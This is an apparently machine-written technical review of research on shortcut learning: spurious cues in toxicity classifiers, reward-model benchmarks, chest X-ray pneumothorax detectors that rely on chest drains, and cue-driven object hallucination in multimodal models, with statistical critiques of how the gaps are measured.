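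Ravuru and Srivastava did not use those annotations, but their ten features included words for six of the eight groups, all except "male" and "female". The edits confirmed all ten for both models. Removing the cues lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 24 to 67 points, far more than any shift on MNLI.

The largest shift was for insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so this feature isn't really spurious. They may also have inflated the other results, since an edit aimed at frequent use of "you", for example, could also remove an insult. In a stricter test on BERT, which removed one cue and kept the others, nine features still passed and only interjections failed (p = 0.068). This considerably strengthens the case for the group words.

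The rules also helped with training. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's final layer on data balanced by cue and label, then measured accuracy on each of the 16 combinations of group and label. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study that balanced the data using human annotations had reached 70.1% on the worst combination. Using all ten features, instead of the nine that passed the stricter test, gave 70.7%. Training runs varied by more than this 1.1-point difference, so the stricter test added little to the statistical screening for this purpose.

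### Candidate shortcuts in reward-model data

Reward models, the scoring models that developers use to train chat models, can use shortcuts too. Ravuru and Srivastava looked for candidate shortcuts in RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, but didn't test any reward model on them.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has six parts. In five of them, each prompt comes with one good answer ("chosen") and three bad ones ("rejected"). The sixth, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

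| Part | Cue in the answer | Goes with | Odds ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82% |
| Safety | Refusal phrase, after a prompt about personal information | Chosen | 161 | 100% |
| Safety | Apology | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% |
| Maths | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% |
| Factuality | Section headers | Chosen | 2.83 | 47% |
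| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 | 84% |

In the remaining part, on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidates passed.

Precision has a different baseline here than on MNLI because three quarters of the answers are bad. In Focus, a precision of 82% is only 7 points better than calling every answer "rejected". In Factuality, a precision of 47% is almost twice the 25% of answers that are good. The published odds ratio of 161 must come from some adjustment for an empty cell, because a precision of 100% means that no rejected answer had the cue, which would make the odds ratio infinite.

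Several of these features are not clearly spurious. In Safety, Malik and colleagues set one answer that doesn't comply with the request against three that do, so refusing is the correct behavior. Ravuru and Srivastava found that the names of Harry Potter houses are correlated with chosen answers in Ties, and attributed this to noise in the annotations. A simpler explanation is that a prompt asked for one of the houses. The length cue in Focus is more likely to be spurious. The rejected answers there respond to slightly altered prompts, and the difference in length may be a by-product of how the model produced them.

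Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, carried out the missing step on other data. They examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the training data of four reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, people had preferred that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had preferred it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then had a language model add these features to new answers, used double rewriting to cancel side effects, and compared the reward models' choices with people's. The models disagreed with people in about 15% of cases for lists and in more than half for jargon. Lists had the stronger link to people's preferences in the training data but led to less disagreement, so the strength of a link is a poor guide to which features will cause problems.

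The direction of a length bias can also vary between models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each model had to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, and the correct answer averaged either 171 or 477 words. An older model did better when the correct answer was long, while several newer ones did worse, probably because their developers had selected training data to discourage a preference for length. We therefore can't infer from a link between length and rejection in RewardBench 2 whether a given reward model favours long or short answers.

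A stricter test both adds and removes the feature. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to suggest why a reward model preferred one answer to another, then added the suggested feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Across three reward models, 44–47% of the suggestions passed the removal test, but only 35–38% passed both, so about a fifth of those that passed the removal test failed the addition test. UNMASK tests only removal, so some of its confirmed features might fail the addition test.

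## Chest X-rays: chest drains as a shortcut for collapsed lung

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung partly or completely collapses. It can be fatal if nobody notices it. On an X-ray, it usually appears as a sharp black region along the edge of the lung, without the blood vessels that normally show there, according to *Chest X-ray Pneumothorax Segmentation Using EfficientNet-B4 Transfer Learning in a U-Net Architecture* (2025). Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a flexible plastic tube inserted through the chest wall to let the air out.

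A chest drain can be easier to see on an X-ray than the air around a collapsed lung, and it usually means a doctor has already found the problem. A model that looks for drains would do well on many hospital images while missing the untreated patients who need it most. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, found that X-rays at their Munich hospital waited about an hour and a half for a radiologist's report. A model could move urgent images to the front of the queue, but patients with drains are already being treated.

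In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) used their models to search 20,000 X-ray studies for cases of pneumothorax that the written reports had missed. They ignored every study in which they detected a drain, because the patient's doctors already knew about the pneumothorax or a similar problem. The search flagged 62 studies, and a radiologist confirmed nine missed cases.

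### How a radiologist noticed the drains

A short program can find the word "never" in a sentence, but someone has to recognise a drain in an image and know what it means. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, describe three ways to find groups of images that have no label of their own and on which a model does badly:

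- Schema completion: an expert lists the important subgroups in advance and labels them in the test data. This can only find subgroups that the expert thinks of.
- Error auditing: an expert looks through the model's mistakes for something they have in common. This can turn up surprises, but the expert may overlook a rare pattern.
- Algorithmic measurement: a program groups the images by the model's internal features and picks out groups with high error rates. An expert still has to work out what the images in a group share.

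Schema completion worked well for hip fractures. A network that caught 98.1% of all fractures caught only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

During an error audit, a radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the drains in the test set so that the team could compare the network's performance on cases with and without them.

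The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive (here, an image with a pneumothorax) above a random negative. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with drains and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the positives had drains, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated.

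Algorithmic measurement also linked chest drains to fewer errors. Of the pneumothorax images in the group with few errors, 84% had drains, compared with 17% in the group with many errors. On bone X-rays, however, the same method failed to separate images with metal implants from the rest.

By 2026, researchers were familiar enough with the suspected shortcut to start by trying to reduce it. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), clinicians described the model they wanted to an AI coding agent, which then built it. One clinician asked for a pneumothorax model that depended less on drains. The agent balanced the training data and penalised the network for encoding whether a drain was present. The model's dependence on drains, measured by partial correlation, fell from 0.53 to 0.07.

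### Test sets that differ only in the positives

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on CheXpert, another public collection. Two data science students with no experience of medical imaging read up on what drains look like and labelled the images independently. They discussed their disagreements and discarded any images they still couldn't agree on. They continued until they had 300 pneumothorax images with drains.

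The team then built three test sets of 600 images each, with 300 positives and 300 drain-free negatives per set. The sets differ only in how many of the positives have drains. The AUCs below are for networks trained on 24,000 CheXpert images, half of which show a pneumothorax. For the NIH images, the team used drain labels from Oakden-Rayner.

| Test set | Positives with drains | Positives without drains | AUC on CheXpert | AUC on NIH-CXR14 |
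|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 150 | 150 | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| All drained | 300 | 0 | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| None drained | 0 | 300 | 0.767 | 0.655 |

The gap between AUCs of 0.85 and 0.77 on CheXpert can't come from the negatives, because neither set contains negatives with drains. Increasing the training data from 4,000 to 24,000 images raised all three AUCs but only narrowed the gap from 0.10 to 0.08. The gap was twice as large on the NIH images as on CheXpert. The NIH images came from a different source than the training data.

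Natural difficulty could still explain the difference in accuracy, because doctors might drain mainly large pneumothoraces, which are easier to see. But a drain that works also makes a pneumothorax smaller. Rueckel and colleagues measured the pneumothoraces in their test images and found similar sizes with and without drains. Among patients with a pneumothorax on one side, 28% of those with drains had a gap of more than 2 cm between lung and chest wall, compared with 32% of those without. About 40% of each group had a gap of less than 1 cm. So at that hospital, size did not make the drained cases easier to detect.

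Pneumothoraces with drains may even be harder to detect. After the training that discouraged the use of drains, Zhao and colleagues' model caught 68% of pneumothoraces without drains but only 55% of those with them. If the drained cases are naturally harder, the gap that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found understates how much their networks rely on drains. But the training may also have overcorrected and taught the model to treat a drain as evidence against a pneumothorax.

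Graf and colleagues found no gap in one of their own networks, which had an AUC of 0.941 both with and without drains. They also tested CheXNet, a well-known network trained on the NIH data, which scored 0.914 with drains and 0.816 without. However, their test set had only 39 pneumothoraces without drains, so their own network's AUC without drains has a margin of error of about ±0.05, and a moderate gap could easily have gone unnoticed.

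### Negatives in both groups

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (August 2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues reported a much smaller gap for MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. They kept the image part of the model fixed and trained small classifiers, called probes, on its internal features. The last probe reached an AUC of 0.840 on NIH images with drains and 0.812 on those without, a gap of 0.028.

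An earlier test casts some doubt on the idea that MedCLIP relies on drains less than the older networks did. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six CLIP-based models without further training in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. Five, including MedCLIP, scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on images with drains, using a measure based on precision and recall. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, had an AUC of 0.45 for pneumothorax on another dataset, so it had little accuracy to lose when drains were absent.

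The more important problem is that Pedersen and colleagues built their subsets differently. They split the negatives as well as the positives:

| Subset | Positives | Negatives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 1,692 | 10,494 | 0.840 |
| No drain | 973 | 12,437 | 0.812 |

An AUC compares positives with negatives, so it depends on which images are in each group. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues compared positives with drains to negatives without them, so a drain helps the model tell the two apart. Pedersen and colleagues also used positives with drains, but their negatives had drains too, so the presence of a drain can't help.

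### Why the two gaps are not comparable

Suppose a model's scores follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and average 0 for patients with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. A pneumothorax and a drain each add 1 to the score, so the model gives a drain as much weight as the disease.

The difference between two such scores has a variance of 2. If positives score d higher than negatives on average, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

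| Positives (average score) | Negatives (average score) | d | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain (2) | No drain (0) | 2 | 0.92 |
| No drain (1) | No drain (0) | 1 | 0.76 |
| Drain (2) | Drain (1) | 1 | 0.76 |
| No drain (1) | Drain (1) | 0 | 0.50 |

Comparing both groups of positives with drain-free negatives, as in the 2022 study, gives an AUC of 0.92 for positives with drains and 0.76 for those without, a gap of 0.16. Splitting the negatives by drain as well, as in the MedCLIP study, gives an AUC of 0.76 in both groups and a gap of 0, because the drain raises the scores of positives and negatives by the same amount. A model that ignored drains would also have an AUC of 0.76 in both groups, so this comparison does not reveal reliance on drains.

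The 2019 figures probably belong with those of Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues. If Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the same negatives for both groups, the overall AUC is the average of 0.94 and 0.77, weighted by the share of positives with drains. A share of 80% would give 0.91, above the published 0.87. But the share in the standard NIH test set is 63% according to the labels that Pedersen and colleagues used, which would give 0.88.

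An AUC within one drain group is still useful. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial model that detects 124 findings, including drains as a separate finding. Its AUC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981 on all the test data and 0.986 after every patient with a drain was removed. This is good evidence that the model works on patients without drains, which is what a hospital most needs to know.

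This result is weak evidence that the model ignores drains, because the filter also removed the negatives with drains. A drain could still cause false alarms in patients whose lungs have re-expanded. The overall AUC would hardly reflect these errors either, because by the study's counts, only about 3% of the positive-negative pairs used to compute it match a positive without a drain to a negative with one.

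### Testing all four combinations

The safest approach is to test on X-rays with every combination of drain and collapsed lung, including those that show a drain but no collapsed lung. Rueckel and colleagues did this with 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. Of the 2,302 X-rays without a collapsed lung, 293 showed drains.

They tested several algorithms, including two of their own prototypes. About half of the positive training images for the earlier prototype had outlines of the collapsed area. Measured against all the negatives, this prototype had an AUC of 0.767 for pneumothoraces with drains and 0.601 for those without. When they compared undrained positives with only drained negatives, it could not tell the two groups apart, whatever the size of the pneumothorax. This result corresponds to the 0.50 in the last row of the made-up example.

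The later prototype was trained with outlines for every positive image, and its AUCs were 0.892 with drains and 0.831 without. Rueckel and colleagues credit the outlines with reducing the gap. They may be right, but they also added training images from other hospitals and a few from their own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outlines.

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (September 2026), Kina and Petersen selected training images so that 75% of positives had a drain and 75% of negatives didn't, to encourage use of the shortcut. They used a balanced split for testing, with equal numbers of images for each of the four combinations of drain and label. They also used an agreement split, reporting one AUC for images where the drain agrees with the label (drained positives and undrained negatives) and another for images where it conflicts (undrained positives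 and drained negatives).

| Model | Dataset | Drain agrees | Drain conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, fully trained | CheXpert | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| DenseNet, fully trained | SIIM-ACR | 0.991 | 0.496 |
| MedSigLIP, image encoder fixed | CheXpert | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| MedImageInsight, image encoder fixed | CheXpert | 0.898 | 0.642 |

An AUC of 0.226 is far worse than chance. The first network scored a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax higher than a patient with an undrained pneumothorax 77% of the time. The test set had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain, so the margin of error is about 0.13, but the true AUC is very probably below 0.5.

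These two AUCs also give a rough idea of how much weight the network puts on drains. If its scores behaved like those of the made-up model, then:

- disease + drain = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.995) = 3.64
- disease − drain = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.226) = −1.06

A pneumothorax would add about 1.3 to the score, and a drain would add about 2.4. Within each drain group, the AUC would be Φ(1.29/√2), or 0.82.

The real within-group figure may be lower. Kina and Petersen also rescaled the network's scores separately for images with and without drains, which roughly cancels the bonus for a drain. The AUC then came to 0.73 both where the drain agreed with the label and where it conflicted. The network had evidently learned something about the disease as well, but the drain had drowned it out. (The correction works only if someone supplies the drain label whenever the model is used.)

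Whether the figure is 0.73 or 0.82, a split like the one in the MedCLIP study would have produced similar AUCs in both groups and failed to reveal a very strong shortcut. MedCLIP's AUCs of 0.840 and 0.812 could therefore occur whether the model relies heavily on drains or not at all.

The made-up model assumes that a network learns the same amount about the disease whether or not it uses drains. In practice, a network that can score well by detecting drains may learn less about lungs, much as the network trained on clothes with matching digits learned almost nothing about clothes. Zhao and colleagues found signs of this. Their debiased model had a higher AUC than the ordinary one on drain-free images in all five test collections, including 0.898 versus 0.701 on images from a hospital in Nagoya. Some of the improvement may come from other changes to the training, such as blending pairs of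 images.

### When another classifier supplies the drain labels

All these comparisons depend on knowing which images have drains. People have labelled drains in several thousand NIH images, all of which show a pneumothorax. To get labels for images without a pneumothorax, Sourget and colleagues trained a network on the human labels and ran it on the remaining images. Pedersen and colleagues reused the network's output.

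Pedersen and colleagues report examining five images themselves, and three of these had a drain despite the label "no drain". The other two were a blank grey picture and a skull X-ray from another collection. The five appear to be the odd images that the paper prints, so the three errors don't mean that 60% of such labels are wrong, but they do show that the labels need checking.

The totals are a better reason for concern. The network found drains in 10,494 of the 22,931 negatives, or 46%. Zhao and colleagues trained their own drain detector on the same human labels and used the same NIH test set. They calculate that if drains played no role, 16% of their model's false alarms would involve drains, so their detector must have found drains in about 16% of the negatives. The two detectors must therefore disagree on at least 30% of the negatives. In the Munich hospital, where people did the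 labelling, 12.7% of the negatives had drains.

Zhao and colleagues report that their detector found every drain in a held-out set of human-labelled images, with an accuracy of 97.1%. But those images also came from patients with a pneumothorax, so the test doesn't measure how well the detector works on images from patients without one, which is what they and Sourget's team needed it for.

The effect of wrong labels depends on which images have them. In the made-up example with drain-free negatives, suppose that 10% of the positives in each group belong in the other. The AUCs change from 0.92 and 0.76 to about 0.90 and 0.78, so the gap shrinks from 0.16 to 0.13 and the model appears to rely on drains less than it does.

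Wrong labels among the negatives can have the opposite effect when both groups contain negatives. Suppose half of the negatives labelled "drain" don't have one. The AUC in the drain group becomes the average of 0.76 and 0.92, or 0.84, while the other group stays at 0.76. This creates a gap of 0.08, where correct labels would give none. MedCLIP's gap of 0.028 could therefore reflect a reliance on drains that is visible only because some labels are wrong. The drained cases could also be slightly easier, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the two AUCs.

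Pedersen and colleagues also looked at the probes' confidence at each stage of the network. It differed between groups only in the late layers, which earlier work had linked to small local cues such as a red square added to the image. But the largest difference there was between images with and without a pneumothorax, so the late layers may simply be where the model detects the disease.

Kina and Petersen had a weak detector too, with an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, so they kept only images whose drain scores would fall in the top or bottom tenth of scores on a validation set. This probably removed many errors, but it also favoured images with obvious drains, which are easier for a network to exploit. The 0.226 on CheXpert may therefore exaggerate how badly a network would do with a more typical mix of drains. The figure was 0.496 on SIIM-ACR, where the drain labels came from an earlier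 study and needed no such selection.

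## Image recognition in multimodal models: ranking photographs by a suspected cue

Many visual cues are a matter of degree, unlike a chest drain, which is either present in an X-ray or absent. For example, a photograph of an otter may show open water, a puddle or only dry rock. Researchers can rank the photographs by how strongly they show the cue and compare a model's accuracy at the two ends of the ranking, without choosing a threshold for "water".

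### Sorting photographs by a network's own features

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) ranked photographs by suspected cues in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They used a classifier trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, because people find the internal features of such networks easier to interpret. For each class, they picked the five features that contributed most to the network's score, giving 5,000 class-feature pairs.

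Reviewers then worked out what each feature responds to by looking at the five photographs in the class that activated it most, heatmaps showing where in each photograph it activated, and copies altered to amplify whatever it detects. A feature that responds to flowers detects the object itself for the class "daisy" but is spurious for "monarch butterfly". The reviewers judged 630 of the class-feature pairs to be spurious, across 357 classes.

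Each photograph in those classes then got a score:

spuriosity = average over the class's spurious features of (activation − class mean) / class standard deviation

Wang and colleagues compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation photographs in each class. All 89 models they tested were less accurate on the lowest-ranked photographs, by roughly 10 to 30 points.

The method can rank photographs only for classes in which human reviewers found a spurious feature, and they found none in 643 of the 1,000 classes. The reviewers also saw only cues that one network had learned and weighted highly, and a model trained on other data might use different ones.

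In 15.7% of the ranked classes, models did worse when the cue was strong. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2 points lower on high-ranked photographs, which tend to show a whole car, so a model may reasonably name the car instead. In the five classes where accuracy fell most, 80% of high-ranked photographs contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of low-ranked ones. Many of the answers counted as errors probably named an object that was in the photograph but wasn't its single ImageNet label.

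The gaps for individual classes were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.69. Wang and colleagues attribute this to shared training data. The similarity could also mean that the low-ranked photographs are harder for any model, for instance because the otters on land are further away.

### How SpurLens chooses a cue

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, replaced the human reviewers with a language model and an object detector. They applied the idea to multimodal language models, which take a photograph and a question and answer in words, and later added results for Qwen3.5, released in February 2026. For each object, such as a fire hydrant, the procedure goes like this:

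1. Ask GPT-4 for 32 things that commonly appear in photographs of the object, such as a road.
2. Filter the list. Further questions to GPT-4 remove cues that are part of the object ("screen" for a laptop), look too much like it, almost always occur with it, or have no clear outline ("sunlight").
3. Run OWLv2, a detector that can search for any object named in words, on every photograph. The photograph's score for a cue is the confidence of the best detection, or 0 if there is none.
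4. Rank the photographs separately for each cue, and keep the K with the highest scores and the K with the lowest.
5. Show each of these to the model with three differently worded yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?", and record the share of "yes" answers.
6. Subtract the average for the bottom K from the average for the top K. Report the cue with the largest gap.

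Leaving out the middle of the ranking avoids most of the photographs where the detector is unsure. However, the resulting accuracy gap describes the extremes and may be smaller for typical photographs. The procedure also only works for cues that a detector can draw a box around, so it can't reveal reliance on lighting or camera angle.

### The recognition gap and the hallucination gap

Hosseini and colleagues ran the procedure on photographs that contain the object and again on photographs that don't. This gives two gaps:

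recognition gap = P("yes" | object, cue) − P("yes" | object, no cue)

hallucination gap = P("yes" | no object, cue) − P("yes" | no object, no cue)

Each gap compares two cells of the four-cell table that have the same correct answer. A model that treats a road as evidence of a hydrant will detect a larger share of the hydrants on roads than of those elsewhere, and will also report hydrants on roads that have none. As in the made-up yes-or-no task, splitting all the photographs only by whether the cue is present could hide the effect.

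Natural difficulty is less likely to produce this pattern. If road scenes were just clearer, the model should be better at answering "no" when they contain no hydrant, as well as "yes" when they do. A recognition gap alone could arise because hydrants are easier to see on a road, and measuring only the hallucination gap doesn't show whether the model misses hydrants elsewhere.

The table shows the results on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes in which people have marked 80 kinds of object. The figures are averages over 79 of these kinds for recognition and 76 for hallucination. K was 100, except in GPT-4o-mini's hallucination test, where Hosseini and colleagues used 50 to save money.

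| Model | Object recognised, strong cue | Object recognised, weak or no cue | Object hallucinated, strong cue | Object hallucinated, weak or no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

The newest model has the smallest gaps on COCO, at 10.5 points for recognition and 6.5 for hallucination. But its recognition gap on 100 ImageNet classes (13.8 points, with K = 50) is about twice that of the older Qwen2-VL (6.7). Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the gaps to rank models. Each model's gap is measured on the cues that affected that model most.

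They also report that cues raised GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate 26-fold on ImageNet, from 0.2% to 5.2%, though that ratio isn't very informative because the rate without cues was so low. On COCO, the rate rose eightfold.

The hallucinations occur in open-ended descriptions as well as in answers to yes-or-no questions. When Hosseini and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to describe COCO photographs in detail, it mentioned the absent object for 8.8% of the photographs with a strong cue and 1.4% of those without one.

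### Other differences between the photographs

Photographs with a strong cue can also differ in other ways from those without it. The largest recognition gap on COCO was for GPT-4o-mini and keyboards, which it recognised 67.2 points more often when the detector found a wrist rest. A photograph with a visible wrist rest is probably a close view of a desk, in which the keyboard is large. Without a wrist rest, the keyboard may be small and at the back of an office. Hosseini and colleagues didn't compare object sizes or measure how well people recognise the objects in the two subsets, so we don't know how much of the gap arises because the objects are harder to see in photographs without the cue.

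Their test on Waterbirds is better controlled, because the dataset's creators pasted the birds onto backgrounds. Given a definition of "waterbird", Qwen2-VL recognised 94.6% of waterbirds on water and 81.4% on land. It also called 36.0% of landbirds on water "waterbirds", compared with 4.0% of those on land. Both differences are what we would expect if the model relied on the background. Hosseini and colleagues give these results little weight because the images are artificial, and Waterbirds covers only one kind of cue.

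The hallucination gap has a different problem, which is that the object may really be in the photograph. Hosseini and colleagues dropped keyboards, dining tables and sports balls from the COCO test because the annotators had often failed to mark them. On ImageNet, they took photographs from 99 other classes and assumed that none contained the object. For "graduation cap", the strongest cue was a diploma, with a gap of 30 to 36 points in all five models. But one of the other classes is "academic gown", and people in gowns who hold diplomas tend to wear graduation caps. "Academic gown" has a similar gap, presumably for the same reason. For "pole", the gap was 47 to 62 points and the usual cue was a street, but most streets have poles.

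These three classes account for about a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's average hallucination gap of 5.1 points on ImageNet. Other classes, such as rackets in photographs of balls, look doubtful too. The agreement between models is a warning sign because five different models are more likely to all be right about the same photographs than to make the same mistake at nearly the same rate.

Hosseini and colleagues also used COCO's object outlines to delete the patches of each photograph that contained the object before the model processed it. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of photographs with a strong cue and 15.1% of those without. Missing labels are a much smaller problem in this test. Both rates are far higher than on ordinary photographs, perhaps because the models had not been trained on images with missing patches, but the difference is again in the direction expected if the models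 rely on the cue.

### Prompts and the vision encoder

Hosseini and colleagues tried five changes to the prompt on Qwen2-VL, Llama-3.2 and LLaVA-v1.6, and none removed the gaps. The changes were taking a majority vote over several wordings, warning the model about misleading backgrounds, having it describe the picture first, listing the possible cues, and naming the strongest cue.

The votes changed little. Asking Qwen2-VL to describe the picture first cut its hallucination rate on photographs with cues from 9.5% to 4.0%, but widened its recognition gap from 6.2 to 12.9 points. For LLaVA, the hallucination rate fell from 12.5% to 5.6% and the recognition gap grew from 6.2 to 17.3 points. The warning about backgrounds, which also asked for a description of all objects, raised the hallucination rate to 16.4% for Qwen2-VL and 24.6% for LLaVA. Most of these prompts seem to make a model more or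 less likely to answer "yes", which reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Naming the strongest cue reduced hallucinations in all three models, by less than a tenth for Llama and by half for Qwen2-VL.

If the problem lies in how a model processes images, written instructions may not fix it. A multimodal model has a vision encoder, which converts patches of an image into lists of numbers, and a language model, which takes those lists as input. To test the encoder alone, Hosseini and colleagues averaged the Qwen2-VL encoder's output across each photograph's patches. They then trained a simple classifier on these averages for each of the 15 classes in HardImageNet, a set of ImageNet classes with strong cues. The classifiers had an average recognition gap of 8.2 points, compared with about 6 for the full model.

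They conclude that the encoder is largely responsible for the bias, but the test doesn't quite show this. Averaging over all patches mixes the object with its background, so a classifier trained on the result will almost inevitably use the background. The language model receives the patches separately and could in principle ignore the irrelevant ones. Across the 15 classes, the correlation between the classifiers' gaps and the full model's was only 0.25, or 0.48 by rank. The encoder passes on information about the cue, as it should, but the language model may be what gives the cue too much weight.

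### The largest of many gaps

SpurLens reports only the cue with the largest gap, so that gap may be inflated. The search for thresholds on SQuAD carries the same risk, but SpurLens uses much smaller subsets.

Suppose a model recognises an object 90% of the time whatever else is in the photograph, and K is 50. The standard error of each subset's accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or 4.2 percentage points, and the standard error of the gap is √2 times that, or 6.0 points. The gap for a single cue averages 0, but the largest of 32 independent gaps averages 2.07 standard errors, or about 12 points, by chance. GPT-4o-mini's reported gap on the 100 ImageNet classes, also with K = 50, was 11.9 points.

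The real inflation should be somewhat smaller, because the filters remove some of the 32 cues, related cues such as snow and ski tracks select many of the same photographs, and averaging over three questions reduces the noise in the answers.

Hosseini and colleagues estimated the inflation directly. For each class and model, they put the photographs in random order 16 times, calculated the gap for each order and kept the largest. They repeated this 16 times and averaged the 16 largest gaps. The table compares these random gaps with the reported ones, in percentage points. HardImageNet also has an older ranking based on features that people had labelled as spurious.

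| Model | COCO: SpurLens | COCO: random | ImageNet: SpurLens | ImageNet: random | HardImageNet: SpurLens | HardImageNet: random | HardImageNet: older ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.4 | 10.6 | 11.9 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 9.1 | 6.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 16.0 | 8.4 | 15.7 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 15.2 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.2 | 14.8 | 8.6 | 17.7 | 9.4 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 12.1 |

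Random orders produce more than half of the reported gap on COCO for all four models. These gaps are averages over dozens of classes, so the remainder is too large to be chance. Even the part that random orders can produce is not necessarily due to chance, because a cue with a strong effect would rank first without any luck, and its measured gap would then need little correction.

Subtracting the random gap gives a rough lower limit on the real gap, because the chance error in the winning cue's gap can't exceed the largest chance error among all the cues. On COCO, the lower limit for the average gap is 9.8 points for GPT-4o-mini and between 6 and 8 points for the other three models in the table. On HardImageNet, it is 0.6 points for Qwen2-VL.

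The random test used 16 orders, but SpurLens may have compared more than 16 cues. If all 32 cues passed the filters, the random gaps should be about 17% larger, and GPT-4o-mini's lower limit on COCO would fall from 9.8 to 8.0.

The paper reports no random test for Qwen3.5. With the model's accuracy on COCO and K = 100, the same formula predicts that the largest of 16 null gaps would average about 7 points, so only 3 or 4 points of its 10.5-point gap exceed what chance would produce on average. For GPT-4o-mini, the formula gives 10.4 points, close to the 10.6 from the random orders. The appendix also lists gaps on HardImageNet for GPT-5.5, also without a random test. Most are below 15 points with K = 50, and chance could explain gaps of that size.

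The gaps for individual cues are less certain than the average gaps. The 67.2-point gap for keyboards and wrist rests is too large to be due to chance. But Qwen2-VL's 9.7-point gap for toasters and cutting boards is about the size of the largest gap that several irrelevant cues would produce by chance.

### Stability and human checks

Hosseini and colleagues offer two more arguments that the gaps are reliable. They varied K and found that the gaps shrink as K grows and level off at around 60. They attribute the decline to the photographs at the ends of the ranking becoming less extreme. But chance inflation of the gaps would also shrink, in proportion to 1/√K. It would fall by only 23% between K = 60 and K = 100, which is easy to mistake for levelling off, so the apparent plateau doesn't show that the inflation has gone.

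Human annotators also checked the detector. For 20 COCO classes, they agreed with it on 89% of the ten highest-ranked photographs and 96% of the ten lowest. For 25 ImageNet classes, they agreed with it on 84% and 95%. However, the detector should do best on these photographs, so agreement may be lower on the top and bottom 50 or 100 used for the main results.

In another check, annotators relabelled the cue in the photographs for 20 pairs of object and cue on COCO, and the team recalculated the gaps with K = 50. The correlation with the original gaps was 0.988, which is good evidence that detector errors don't distort the results much. The check doesn't address the problem of picking the largest gap. Both calculations used the model's answers to the same photographs, so a gap that was large by chance would be just as large with perfect labels.

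### Gaps without the selection

The older HardImageNet ranking avoids the selection because it has only one order per class, and nobody used the multimodal models' answers to choose it. The gaps of 5.8 to 12.1 points in the last column of the table therefore need no correction for luck. Their standard error is about 1.5 points, with 15 classes and K = 50. They are probably the cleanest recognition results in the paper, though natural difficulty could still explain some of them.

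For hallucination, Hosseini and colleagues also ran a cruder test that doesn't depend on selecting cues. For each COCO object, they compared photographs of related things, such as other vehicles for "bus", with photographs from unrelated categories. GPT-4o-mini hallucinated the object in 2.6% of the related photographs and 0.5% of the unrelated ones, and Llama-3.2 did so in 9.6% and 3.1%. They also used Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 photographs per class that contain a known cue but not the object. On these, GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate was 3.2%, compared with 0.3% on random photographs, and the other three models' rates were between 9.5% and 12.5%, compared with 1.1% to 2.2%. So the effect is real, but smaller than it appears with the selected cues.

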